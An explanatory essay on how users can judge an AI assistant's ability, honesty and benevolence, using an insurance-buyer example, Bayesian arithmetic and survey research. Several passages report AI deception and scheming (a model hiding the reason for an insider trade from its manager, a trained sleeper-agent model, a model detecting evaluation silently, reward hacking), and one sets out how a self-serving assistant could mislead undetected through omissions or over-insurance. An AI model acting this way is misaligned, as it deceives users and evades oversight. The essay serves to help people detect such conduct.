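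Someone who cared only about expected earnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids were lower and fell by only 6 cents, rather than 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing this well could explain some of their caution, but probably not all of their weak response to errors.

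These reactions are milder than some earlier research suggests. Anthis and colleagues describe studies of simpler algorithms in which people abandoned a tool after minor mistakes and judged it more harshly than a human adviser, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. Other studies of older systems found that people favoured algorithms over human judgement. How much other evidence people have about a system may partly explain the difference.

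In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), people saw a single chatbot answer and then learned whether it was right. When the answer came with some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. People had no other information to judge the chatbot by, so one error had a large effect on their trust.

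### Uneven skill

If an AI system answers twenty grammar questions correctly, that is weak evidence that it will be right about flood exclusions in an insurance policy. Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the way AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one, sometimes because of a small change in phrasing.

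People carry their expectations from one task to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people whose expectations were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with expectations about 3 points higher, even though the assistant's accuracy on grammar had no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. Some carry-over is sensible without other information, but it can mislead someone who moves from a system's best task to its worst. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports that, when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. People's guesses about what else a model can do may lead them to use it where it fails.

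Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems harder to predict. The bids differed by only about a cent, which could easily be chance. In their view, people may accept a system with weaknesses unlike a human's as long as they can see where those weaknesses are. For example, people trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation.

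### Fluent errors and stated confidence

An error helps users judge a system's ability only if they notice it. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, when it needs little water and indirect light. Another gave the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 milligrams instead of 100. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63. The right and wrong answers had the same layout and tone, and people who didn't know the subject had little else to judge by.

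Makers could help by displaying how confident the system is. In the same experiment, participants rated answers 3.77 for accuracy when they came with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when they came with a low-confidence one. The signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though both effects were small. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some read it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so there was no need to check again.

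An AI adviser's stated confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the adviser expressed high certainty and about 5.6 when it expressed low certainty.

With enough feedback, people can learn to discount an overconfident system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI system then gave its answer as to which colour had more dots, along with its confidence in that answer, and participants had to say whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the system's confidence related to its accuracy. Over 50 rounds with an overconfident system, the share of correct judgements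 rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten.

For some participants, the system was more often right when it expressed less confidence. They improved too, from 42 to 69 per cent, but 44 per cent of them never properly learned the pattern. In the other groups, fewer than 15 per cent failed to learn. People seem able to correct for a system that exaggerates, but many struggle to accept that a more confident answer could be more likely to be wrong. All participants learned the truth immediately after every round, which rarely happens to someone asking for medical or career advice.

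### Users who do not check

In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent said that they checked AI answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said that they always did. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that 85 per cent of users in another survey compared answers with outside sources. Other surveys suggest much less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content, and another in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking it.

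The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap, since a person can check occasionally and still accept most answers unchecked. Records of behaviour avoid this problem. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) describes a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time on every platform tested. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway, including those from systems with less accurate references. A few may have checked in other ways, such as a separate search.

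People's judgments of a system's ability also depend on which answers they check. Someone who checks only answers that look suspicious will catch clumsy errors but count fluent ones as correct, so the system's record will look better than it is. Displaying uncertainty can help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw no uncertainty display checked right and wrong answers at similar rates. When the display showed uncertainty about the output as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 51 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces, made no clear difference.

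### Predictability and silent updates

Predictability can seem easier to judge than ability, because a user can compare an answer with earlier ones without knowing which is right. Language models produce text with some randomness, so the same request can have different results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency in whether a system succeeds from consistency in the steps it takes and in the time and money it uses. A user who sees only the final answer can at best judge whether the system succeeds consistently.

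Repeating a question reveals only some of an AI system's failures. Suppose two systems are each right 80 per cent of the time, but one always fails on the same fifth of questions and the other fails at random on a fifth of its attempts. A user who repeats questions will notice the second system's inconsistency, but the first will repeat its wrong answers and seem dependable.

Past consistency is also a poor guide if the maker changes the system. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes earlier research showing that deployed models can change substantially, often without explicit notice to users. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recounts a well-known early case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. A change in formatting can stop code from running, so the model may not have become that much worse at programming, but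 a user who pasted the code straight into a program would have had the same trouble either way.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed between two tests, run two months apart under the same model name.

An unannounced update can make even a careful user's record misleading. Suppose the user checks 20 answers from the good system, all of them right, and the maker then replaces it with the mediocre one. The user checks 20 more and finds four errors. From the new answers alone, the odds would be about 16 to 1 that the system is mediocre. But a user who doesn't know about the update will combine them with the old ones and still think the system is nearly twice as likely to be good as mediocre.

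## Why are honesty and benevolence harder to judge than ability?

A user who checks 20 of an assistant's answers learns something about its ability, at least until the next update, but those answers may contain no evidence about whether the assistant is honest or on the user's side. Almost any task tests ability, while honesty and benevolence are tested only when the assistant or its maker would gain from misleading the user. Users seldom know when that is the case. Even in those cases, they may have nothing to notice, or no way to interpret what they notice.

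### Shared interests

An observation helps someone choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. An honest assistant and a self-serving one would give the same recipe for lentil soup and find the same bug in a program, because nobody gains from a wrong answer. A maker that wants to sell the user something next year also has a good reason to please them this year. The user therefore learns nothing from these good answers about what the assistant would do if the user's interests conflicted with the maker's.

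Suppose three in every 100 of the insurance buyer's conversations involve a choice between three products, one of which pays the assistant's maker a commission. If commissions are unrelated to quality, the product that pays the commission will also be the best one for her about a third of the time, so a self-serving assistant has a reason to mislead her in only about two conversations in 100. She could get months of excellent help with letters and recipes before the first of these, and she wouldn't recognise it because she doesn't know which product pays the commission.

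Engineers can create such a conflict deliberately, but a system's behaviour may depend on something they didn't think to vary. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares untrustworthy AI systems to employees who betray their organisations. One of its examples is the "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers trained to start behaving differently on a certain date. Until that date, its conversations would look just like a harmless model's, however many somebody inspected. The researchers built in this behaviour, so the example doesn't show that it is common.

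### Deception that works

A user can discover an assistant's lack of ability without looking for it, for example when code it wrote crashes. Dishonesty is harder to discover because deception works only while the user doesn't notice it. Users therefore know only about the deceptions that failed, and a user who has never caught an assistant lying can't tell from that alone whether it is honest or a skilful liar.

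Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model received an insider tip about a stock and traded on it, although it knew the company disapproved of insider trading. It consistently hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager. A manager who read only the reports would have had no reason to object. Martin and Mercer caution that the model may not have intended to deceive in the way a person would, but the manager would be misinformed either way.

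In the insurance case, the assistant might falsely tell the buyer that the cheapest policy excludes burst pipes. She then rules out that policy without reading its documents. If the assistant had lied about the policy she bought, a rejected claim might eventually have exposed the lie, but she will never make a claim on a policy she didn't buy.

Greater ability makes honesty harder to judge. An assistant that understands insurance well and knows what a buyer is likely to look up can more easily choose falsehoods she won't check. As a deceptive assistant becomes more capable, its record of correct answers improves because its ability has improved, but its record of apparent honesty improves only because users catch it less often.

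### True statements that mislead

An assistant can also mislead a user without saying anything false. It can leave out a flood exclusion or, more subtly, choose a comparison that favors one policy. If the policy that pays a commission has the fastest claims service and the worst cover, the assistant can rank all three policies by claims speed, and a buyer who checked every figure would find it correct.

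Users can fact-check what an answer contains, but to notice an omission they need to know what a complete answer would have contained, which is roughly the knowledge they came to the assistant for. A professional tester can solve this problem by listing the key facts in advance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one such test, part of a set of coding evaluations, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Nothing suggests that anyone gained from these omissions, but a user without the list would have had trouble noticing them, and would have just as much trouble noticing omissions that did benefit someone.

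Even a buyer who discovers an omission has a weaker case against the assistant than if she had caught a false statement. The assistant had to leave something out, so she would have to show that it should have included what it omitted and that it had a bad reason for omitting it.

### Advice that nobody can check afterwards

Economists classify goods by when buyers find out what they are getting. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives everyday examples. Petrol is an ordinary good, because drivers already know what it is like. Clothes are search goods, which shoppers can inspect before they pay. Wine is an experience good, because drinkers learn its quality when they open the bottle. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose value to the buyer remains uncertain even after use. Car repairs are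 a standard example, because a driver whose car now runs still doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox or only a new seal.

The seller of a credence good often diagnoses the problem and profits from fixing it. In their review *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe that the customer's concern "does not disappear even after repair and payment of the bill". The customer may have paid for work that was unnecessary or never done.

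Insurance advice is partly a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after they buy. A flood would show a buyer that the assistant had recommended too little cover, although most houses never flood, but she will probably never find out if it recommended too much. Even if her policy covers risks she doesn't face, the insurer can still pay her claim for a burst pipe promptly, and she may think better of the assistant as a result. An assistant that wanted to exploit her without getting caught would therefore do best to over-insure her.

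Markets for credence goods work better than this suggests. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) attributes this partly to human experts being more honest than purely self-interested people would be, and partly to customers trusting them more than theory predicts. The paper leaves open whether customers would trust AI experts as much, and how honest language models would be if they had strong incentives to cheat. It also identifies legal liability as the one institution that reliably keeps such markets going, though it notes that enforcement is imperfect. Liability would probably help the buyer more if the assistant left her under-insured than over-insured, because a rejected claim gives her a loss to complain about, whereas she may never realize that she bought too much cover.

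### One lie against many truths

People judge honesty and ability by different rules. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979) that people expect an honest person to behave honestly almost all the time, but expect a dishonest person to behave honestly or dishonestly as it suits them. One theft is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while one paid bill is hardly evidence of honesty, because even a thief pays for most of his shopping. The reverse is true of ability. A brilliant win at chess is stronger evidence than a loss, because a strong player can lose through carelessness but a weak one can't win brilliantly.

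In *Social Judgment and Social Memory* (1987), John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found that bad behaviour affected impressions of a person's honesty more than good behaviour did, while clever behaviour affected impressions of their intelligence more than stupid behaviour did.

One impressive success may be enough to show that an assistant can do something at all. If it finds a bug that a team of programmers had been hunting for a week, it can find difficult bugs. This rule for ability is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which one error cancelled out about eight correct answers, because that calculation compared two assistants that could both do the task and differed only in how often they got it right.

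No single act can prove honesty the way a difficult task can prove ability, because a dishonest assistant can do anything an honest one can. The closest equivalent is an admission against the speaker's interest, such as telling an insurance buyer that the best policy is one that pays the assistant's maker no commission. This is better evidence than a true statement about a subject with no commission at stake, such as soup. But the buyer would have to know about the commission to recognise the admission as evidence, and a dishonest assistant might give up a small commission to win her trust before a larger purchase.

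A long clean record can increase the damage a lie does. Martin and Mercer suggest that users may trust a model too much if it is right most of the time, and so miss a very harmful lie. If an assistant has been right about train times for a year, the buyer may take its word on the house when she might otherwise have read the exclusions herself.

The rule for people may not apply to AI systems. Someone who lies about money may well lie about other things, because both reflect the same character. But training could make an assistant unreliable about its maker's products and scrupulous about everything else. One lie would then reveal less about the rest of its conduct than it would in a person, and good conduct on other subjects would be weaker evidence that it is reliable about those products.

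### Errors, guesses and lies

One lie is strong evidence only if the user knows it was a lie. Martin and Mercer point out that we lose some trust in a person who says untrue things even if they believe them, more if they know the statements are untrue, and still more if they are lying to manipulate us. Suppose the assistant tells the buyer, "Yes, this policy covers burst pipes," and it doesn't. The buyer can't tell from that sentence whether the assistant learned from an out-of-date document, had no information and produced the most plausible-sounding answer, or had the correct information and concealed it.

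Chatbots are known for making things up, which also makes it easier for a dishonest one to pass off a lie as a mistake. If a human broker misstated the main exclusion in an insurance policy, the customer would expect an explanation, but if an AI assistant did so, most users would probably assume it had made another mistake.

Guessing is common among AI systems, but some do it far more than others. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer, instead of admitting it. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both guessed 50 per cent of the time at their maximum effort settings. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 55 per cent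 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Testers can measure how often a model guesses because they have an answer key. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 11 per cent on the rest, it would give about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that knew as much but guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 25. Someone using that model to look up unfamiliar facts would get 83 confident answers out of every 100 questions and couldn't tell which 25 were wrong.

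Users can see how often a model declines to answer, but they can't interpret this without the key either. On the same arithmetic, Argon would decline about 50 questions in 100 and Carbon about 37. About ten of Carbon's 13 extra answers would be correct, so most of the difference comes from Carbon's ability to answer more questions correctly. A user who can't check the answers might conclude instead that Carbon is less candid.

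A high guessing rate doesn't prove dishonesty, because the test counts both innocent errors and overstated confidence as guesses. The test also misses lies told for someone's benefit, since nobody gains from a wrong answer to a quiz question. An assistant could always admit when it doesn't know something and still favour policies that pay a commission.

### A hundred conversations with no visible problem

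Bayes' rule shows how little a clean record is worth under these conditions. Suppose a self-serving assistant misleads its user in 2 per cent of conversations and the user notices one time in ten. A visible problem then turns up in 0.2 per cent of conversations, and the chance of having 100 conversations without one is

0.998^100 ≈ 0.82

Assume for now that an honest assistant never does anything that looks like deception, so its chance of a clean run is 1. If the user started at even odds, the probability that the assistant is honest is now

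1 ÷ (1 + 0.82) ≈ 0.55

After the 100 conversations, the user's confidence has risen from 50 per cent to 55, whereas in the earlier calculation about ability, 20 correct answers were enough to raise it from 50 per cent to 97. A self-serving assistant would have misled the user roughly twice in the 100 conversations, and the user would probably have missed it both times.

The rates are invented, so it matters how the result changes with them. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

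| Change | Confidence that the assistant is honest |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The user notices one deception in 100 | Just over 50% |
| The user notices half of all deceptions | 73% |
| The user notices every deception | 88% |
| The self-serving assistant misleads in 10% of conversations | 73% |
| The user has 1,000 clean conversations | 88% |
| The user starts at 80% confidence | 83% |
| The user starts at 20% confidence | 23% |
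| One user in ten notices every deception and the others notice none | 52% |

The result depends mainly on how often users catch a deception, which is the rate at which the assistant misleads them multiplied by the share of deceptions they notice. An assistant that misleads people constantly but skilfully can therefore have the same visible record as one that does so rarely and clumsily. The starting estimate also matters a great deal. Two users who begin at 80 and 20 per cent will still disagree almost as much after each has had 100 conversations in which they notice no deception.

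The last row drops the assumption that the user has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing each deception. Noticing may instead depend on expertise. A retired insurance broker might catch every misleading answer about exclusions, while most people would catch none, however many they read. A user who doesn't know which group they belong to should end up only 52 per cent confident.

Under the original assumptions, a user would need about 1,470 clean conversations to reach 95 per cent. At one a day, that would take four years, and by then the maker would probably have replaced the model several times.

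Real assistants also make innocent mistakes. Suppose that the user starts at even odds and notices an innocent mistake in 1 per cent of conversations with either assistant, and that deceptions raise the self-serving assistant's rate of noticed false answers to 1.2 per cent. After 100 conversations with no noticed false answers, the user should still be about 55 per cent confident that the assistant is honest. But a single false answer no longer proves that the assistant is self-serving. It is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the self-serving assistant, so a user who notices one in the first conversation should be only about 55 per cent confident that the assistant is self-serving.

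### Looking inside the system

If honesty is a match between what a system says and what it represents internally, the obvious test is to read the representation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have made some progress on this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers recording the studied model's internal state, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close, which pushes the first to write descriptions that carry information about the activation.

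When Anthropic used the tool to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model that represents something without saying it has at least one of the things it would need to deceive. This bears on the view, which Martin and Mercer share with several philosophers, that language models are bullshitters and not liars because they neither know nor care whether what they say is true. The finding also makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, since a model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one.

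However, the descriptions are not transcripts of the model's thoughts, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could therefore help the second model rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Partly for this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. If the tool described the insurance assistant as "favouring the partner's policy", that would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof.

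Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but has shifted much of its effort to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Displayed reasoning is the closest most users get to looking inside a system, so they are becoming less able to see how it reaches its answers.

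Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly. The loss of the older goal matters here because finding a sign of dishonesty is easier than ruling dishonesty out. A monitor can raise an alarm when it detects a pattern. But if there is no alarm, nobody can conclude that a model has no hidden tendency to favour its maker without knowing that the monitor detects every form that tendency could take.

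Some researchers are more hopeful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The company built detectors that pick up this signal as the model works. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if he is right, a fuller account of what a model represents may be closer than it seemed.

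Benevolence would still be harder to read than honesty, because no single representation has to correspond to it. An assistant might favour certain policies without representing that it was serving the insurer.

The insurance buyer can't carry out any of these examinations on a commercial assistant. She would have to trust the maker to do them and report the results truthfully. Users of open models, which anyone can download, could in principle examine a model themselves, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for several of these models.

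### Evidence users can get

The calculation above describes a user who waits for problems to turn up. A user who goes looking for them can learn more.

The buyer can paste in the three policies with the insurers' names removed and ask for a recommendation, then ask again in a new conversation with the names restored. She should try each version several times, because answers vary at random. If the assistant repeatedly prefers one policy without names and another with them, the names are influencing it. A famous name might also influence an honest assistant, which could reasonably consider the insurer's reputation. And if the bias works through something other than names, such as a preference for policies with many optional extras, the assistant will show the same bias in both versions.

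She can also ask the assistant to argue against its own recommendation. If it then mentions a flood exclusion it had left out, she knows the omission wasn't due to ignorance. The assistant may only have been keeping its answer short, but learning about the exclusion is useful to her whatever the motive.

Users can also judge an assistant's honesty by checking claims it makes in passing. The buyer can't easily judge which policy is best, but she can look up whether an insurer offers a 14-day cancellation period. She can also ask whether the assistant's maker earns a commission and compare the reply with the maker's terms of service. Poor knowledge of insurance wouldn't easily explain a false answer about commissions, although the assistant might not know its maker's business arrangements. True answers are weaker evidence because a strategic deceiver would be accurate about anything easy to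 look up, so checks are most useful when the assistant can't predict what the user will check.

Pooling experience helps much more, because it multiplies the chances of noticing a problem. Under the original assumptions, with no innocent mistakes, 15 users with 100 clean conversations each could be 95 per cent confident that the assistant was honest if they combined their experience, while each user alone would be 55 per cent confident.

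Honest assistants make mistakes and attract complaints too, so a large number of complaints proves little. How often the errors favour the assistant's maker is more revealing. Suppose innocent mistakes favour the maker half the time and deceptions always do. With the rates used above, about 58 per cent of the self-serving assistant's noticed errors would favour its maker, compared with 50 per cent for the honest one. Telling the two assistants apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about 210 noticed errors on average, or some 17,600 conversations. No individual will have that many, but a popular assistant's users could have them within minutes. Somebody would still have to collect the errors and record whom each one favoured.

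Existing collections of user feedback are less systematic. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published ten days after Artificial Analysis released its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) described feedback on the model as mostly negative. He thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is relevant to benevolence because it concerns whom the model is working to satisfy, and a user could hardly have discovered it from one disappointing session. But people who post about a new model are not a random sample of its users, and Mowshowitz's view that it "seems pretty misaligned" is his own reading of their reports.

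Pooled reports also contain only what somebody noticed. If an assistant buys too much insurance for a million households and none of them notices, there will be no complaints to pool. A consumer group could detect this by inventing a few hundred households, asking the assistant to insure each one, and paying an independent broker to compare its choices with what those households need.

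## Do people tell honesty and benevolence apart, or form one impression?

The insurance buyer could reasonably think that her assistant tells the truth but works for the insurer, or that it means well but would lie to spare her worry. Either view requires her to judge honesty and benevolence separately. She has little evidence about either, so she may instead judge both from a general feeling that the assistant is decent. Researchers try to find out which happens by giving people questionnaires and studying which answers correlate.

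### How a questionnaire can reveal two judgements

Suppose 400 people rate an assistant from 1 to 7 on six statements, three about honesty and three about benevolence. If they judge the two qualities separately, people who agree with one honesty statement will tend to agree with the other two, but their honesty ratings won't predict their benevolence ratings. If they form a single impression, people who agree with any one statement will tend to agree with the other five.

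Researchers can find such groups with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying judgements, called factors, that would explain the correlations among the answers. In exploratory factor analysis, they derive the groups from the answers. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the groups in advance and check how well these reproduce the correlations. A statement's loading is the strength of its link to a factor and usually falls between 0 and 1.

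Factors can also correlate with each other. If the correlation between honesty and benevolence is 1, people who think the assistant more honest also think it more benevolent, without exception. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two factors have in common, which is 36 per cent for a correlation of 0.6 and 94 per cent for 0.97. When the correlation is close to 1, the second factor adds almost no information, so researchers usually combine the two.

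However, a correlation measures how two ratings vary together across people and doesn't depend on their averages. If everyone rated an assistant exactly two points lower for benevolence than for honesty, the correlation would be 1, even though they had all told the two qualities apart.

### One factor for both

In *Trust in AI and its role in the acceptance of AI technologies* (2023), Choung, David and Ross wrote 11 statements about AI based on the model of ability, benevolence and integrity. In their exploratory analysis, the benevolence and integrity statements formed a single factor, which they called human-like trust, and the competence statements formed a separate one, which they called functionality trust.

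Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found the same merging in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They gave these statements to 403 American adults who had just read a short description of a fictional new chatbot and had not yet talked to it. When the researchers treated benevolence and integrity as separate factors, the two correlated at 0.966, which means they shared about 93 per cent of their variation. Separating them barely improved the model's fit, from 0.955 to 0.957 on an index where 1 is the best possible score. Each factor was also more closely tied to the other than to its own statements, so the researchers went back to two factors, human-like trust and functionality trust. That division held up better, since describing the chatbot as Chinese instead of American lowered only human-like trust.

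In one British study, even that division was absent, and the answers formed a single factor. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, surveyed 752 people who used a language model almost daily or relied on it heavily. Participants rated their usual model from 0 to 10 on the eight statements of the PT-LLM-8 scale, which cover accuracy, data security, fairness, safety, performance across topics, clear explanations, use of feedback and compliance with the law.

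This is weaker evidence about honesty and benevolence than it may seem. No statement concerned benevolence. The statement closest to honesty was that the model would provide "factually accurate and reliable" information, which an honest but badly informed assistant would fail to do. A quality also normally needs several statements to form its own factor. All eight statements completed the phrase "I trust my primary LLM will", which may have encouraged people to answer based on their general level of trust.

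The average ratings suggest that people made distinctions. They rated their model 7.9 for performing well across topics but only 5.9 for handling their data securely. Someone with a favourable overall impression would tend to rate both higher, but could still have more doubts about data security.

### Honesty as part of competence

People do not always form a single impression of honesty and benevolence. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) started with 14 statements on competence, benevolence, integrity, transparency and social-emotional responsiveness (warmth and an understanding of feelings). They surveyed 934 Chinese adults in December 2025. They looked for factors in the answers of 455 participants and checked the result with the other 479.

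The factor analysis produced three factors, and neither integrity nor benevolence was one of them. The two integrity statements, about truthfulness and not deceiving people, grouped with competence (loadings of 0.59 and 0.42, compared with 0.21 and 0.30 on warmth). Two of the three benevolence statements also grouped with competence (0.59 and 0.50), while the third, that AI tools "care about my well-being and health", grouped with warmth.

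People may have treated truthfulness as getting facts right, which would be understandable with chatbots because a user who sees a false answer usually can't tell a lie from a mistake. They may also have thought of helpfulness as something a good tool does, whether or not it cares about them.

Lai and colleagues removed the four statements that had grouped with competence. Their final scale has ten statements measuring instrumental trust (what the tools can do), relational trust (care, warmth and social skill) and transparency-grounded trust. It has no direct measure of honesty, so researchers can't use it to find out whether people think AI deceives them. The transparency statements don't measure this either, because they have the form "I would trust generative AI tools more if…". Someone who suspects chatbots of lying and someone who already trusts them could both agree that seeing sources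 would increase their trust.

### Evidence that people separate them

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of separate judgements in an experiment with 270 American Reddit users. All the participants saw the same Reddit discussion about COVID-19 vaccines, with an AI assistant's panel beside it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check). Half the panels, also chosen at random, included a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its analysis.

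People were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the groups can show what the panel's features caused. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things. But after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests, the extra functions had no reliable effect on how intelligent, able, honest or benevolent the assistant seemed.

The explanation raised ratings of benevolence slightly. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time in a single test, but the chance of at least one such result in 12 independent tests is roughly one in five. The estimated effect on integrity was about 70 per cent as large and even less certain. So neither feature clearly changed one moral judgement without changing the other.

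The evidence that people tell honesty and benevolence apart comes from correlations. Integrity and benevolence formed separate factors that correlated at 0.62, far below the 0.966 in the data from Liu and colleagues. Integrity correlated slightly more strongly with ability, at 0.67, which fits the Chinese finding that people group truthfulness with competence. Average ratings also differed, with participants giving the assistant 5.4 for ability, 4.8 for integrity and 4.1 for benevolence on a seven-point scale.

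Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person tended to rate it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more honest or more able. The standardised coefficients linking anthropomorphism to each rating were 0.34 for benevolence, 0.07 for integrity and 0.02 for ability.

Mao and colleagues did not randomly vary how humanlike the assistant seemed, and participants gave all these ratings in the same survey. Seeing an assistant as a person may lead people to think it has their interests at heart, or feeling that it is on their side may make it seem like a person. The wording of the statements may also have contributed to the link between the ratings. One of the four anthropomorphism statements was that the assistant "has its own intentions". Anyone who thinks a machine can't have intentions would probably reject both this and the benevolence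 statement that it "has my best interests in mind".

The measure of intelligence had a similar problem, because it included a rating from "irresponsible" to "responsible". Holding intelligence constant therefore also removed part of a moral judgement, which may have weakened the link between anthropomorphism and integrity.

### Do people merge these qualities in other people?

People also merge honesty and benevolence when they judge humans. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared language models with about 1,000 human participants. Each participant read about one person, such as a senior manager or a babysitter, and decided how far to trust them, for example by choosing how many hours to leave a child with the babysitter. Participants then rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity.

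The researchers varied the three qualities independently, so a description could combine high integrity with low benevolence. Participants' ratings of the three qualities were still strongly correlated, especially those for integrity and benevolence. The ratings would have been nearly unrelated if participants had judged each quality only from the part of the description that concerned it. The table shows these correlations alongside those from the Reddit experiment.

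| Who participants judged | Integrity and benevolence | Integrity and ability | Benevolence and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Friend seeking a business loan | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Friend founding a nonprofit | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Trip instructor | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Babysitter | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| AI assistant on Reddit (Mao and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

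The figures for people understate the merging compared with the last row. Noise in respondents' answers lowers these correlations between average scores, whereas Mao and colleagues' method corrects for it. If noise made up 10 per cent of the variation in each score, correcting for it would raise the correlations between integrity and benevolence in the first five rows to between 0.80 and 0.96. The comparison is rough because the studies used different statements, but it gives no reason to think that merging is special to AI.

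The language models' ratings of integrity and benevolence were less closely correlated than people's. When Lerman and Dover gave five models from OpenAI and Google the same kinds of descriptions, the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.73, depending on the model and the person described.

When people merge the two qualities, it is also hard to tell which one they act on. Participants lent the friend about $8,900 more for each extra point of perceived integrity, but about $7,500 less for each extra point of perceived benevolence. Lerman and Dover take this as a sign that people are wary of kindness when money is at stake. That may be right, since a soft-hearted borrower might give the money away. But few participants can have rated the friend high on one quality and low on the other, so the estimates depend on a small number of people. The statistical model also explained only about 4 per cent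 of the variation in loans.

### Why the judgements merge

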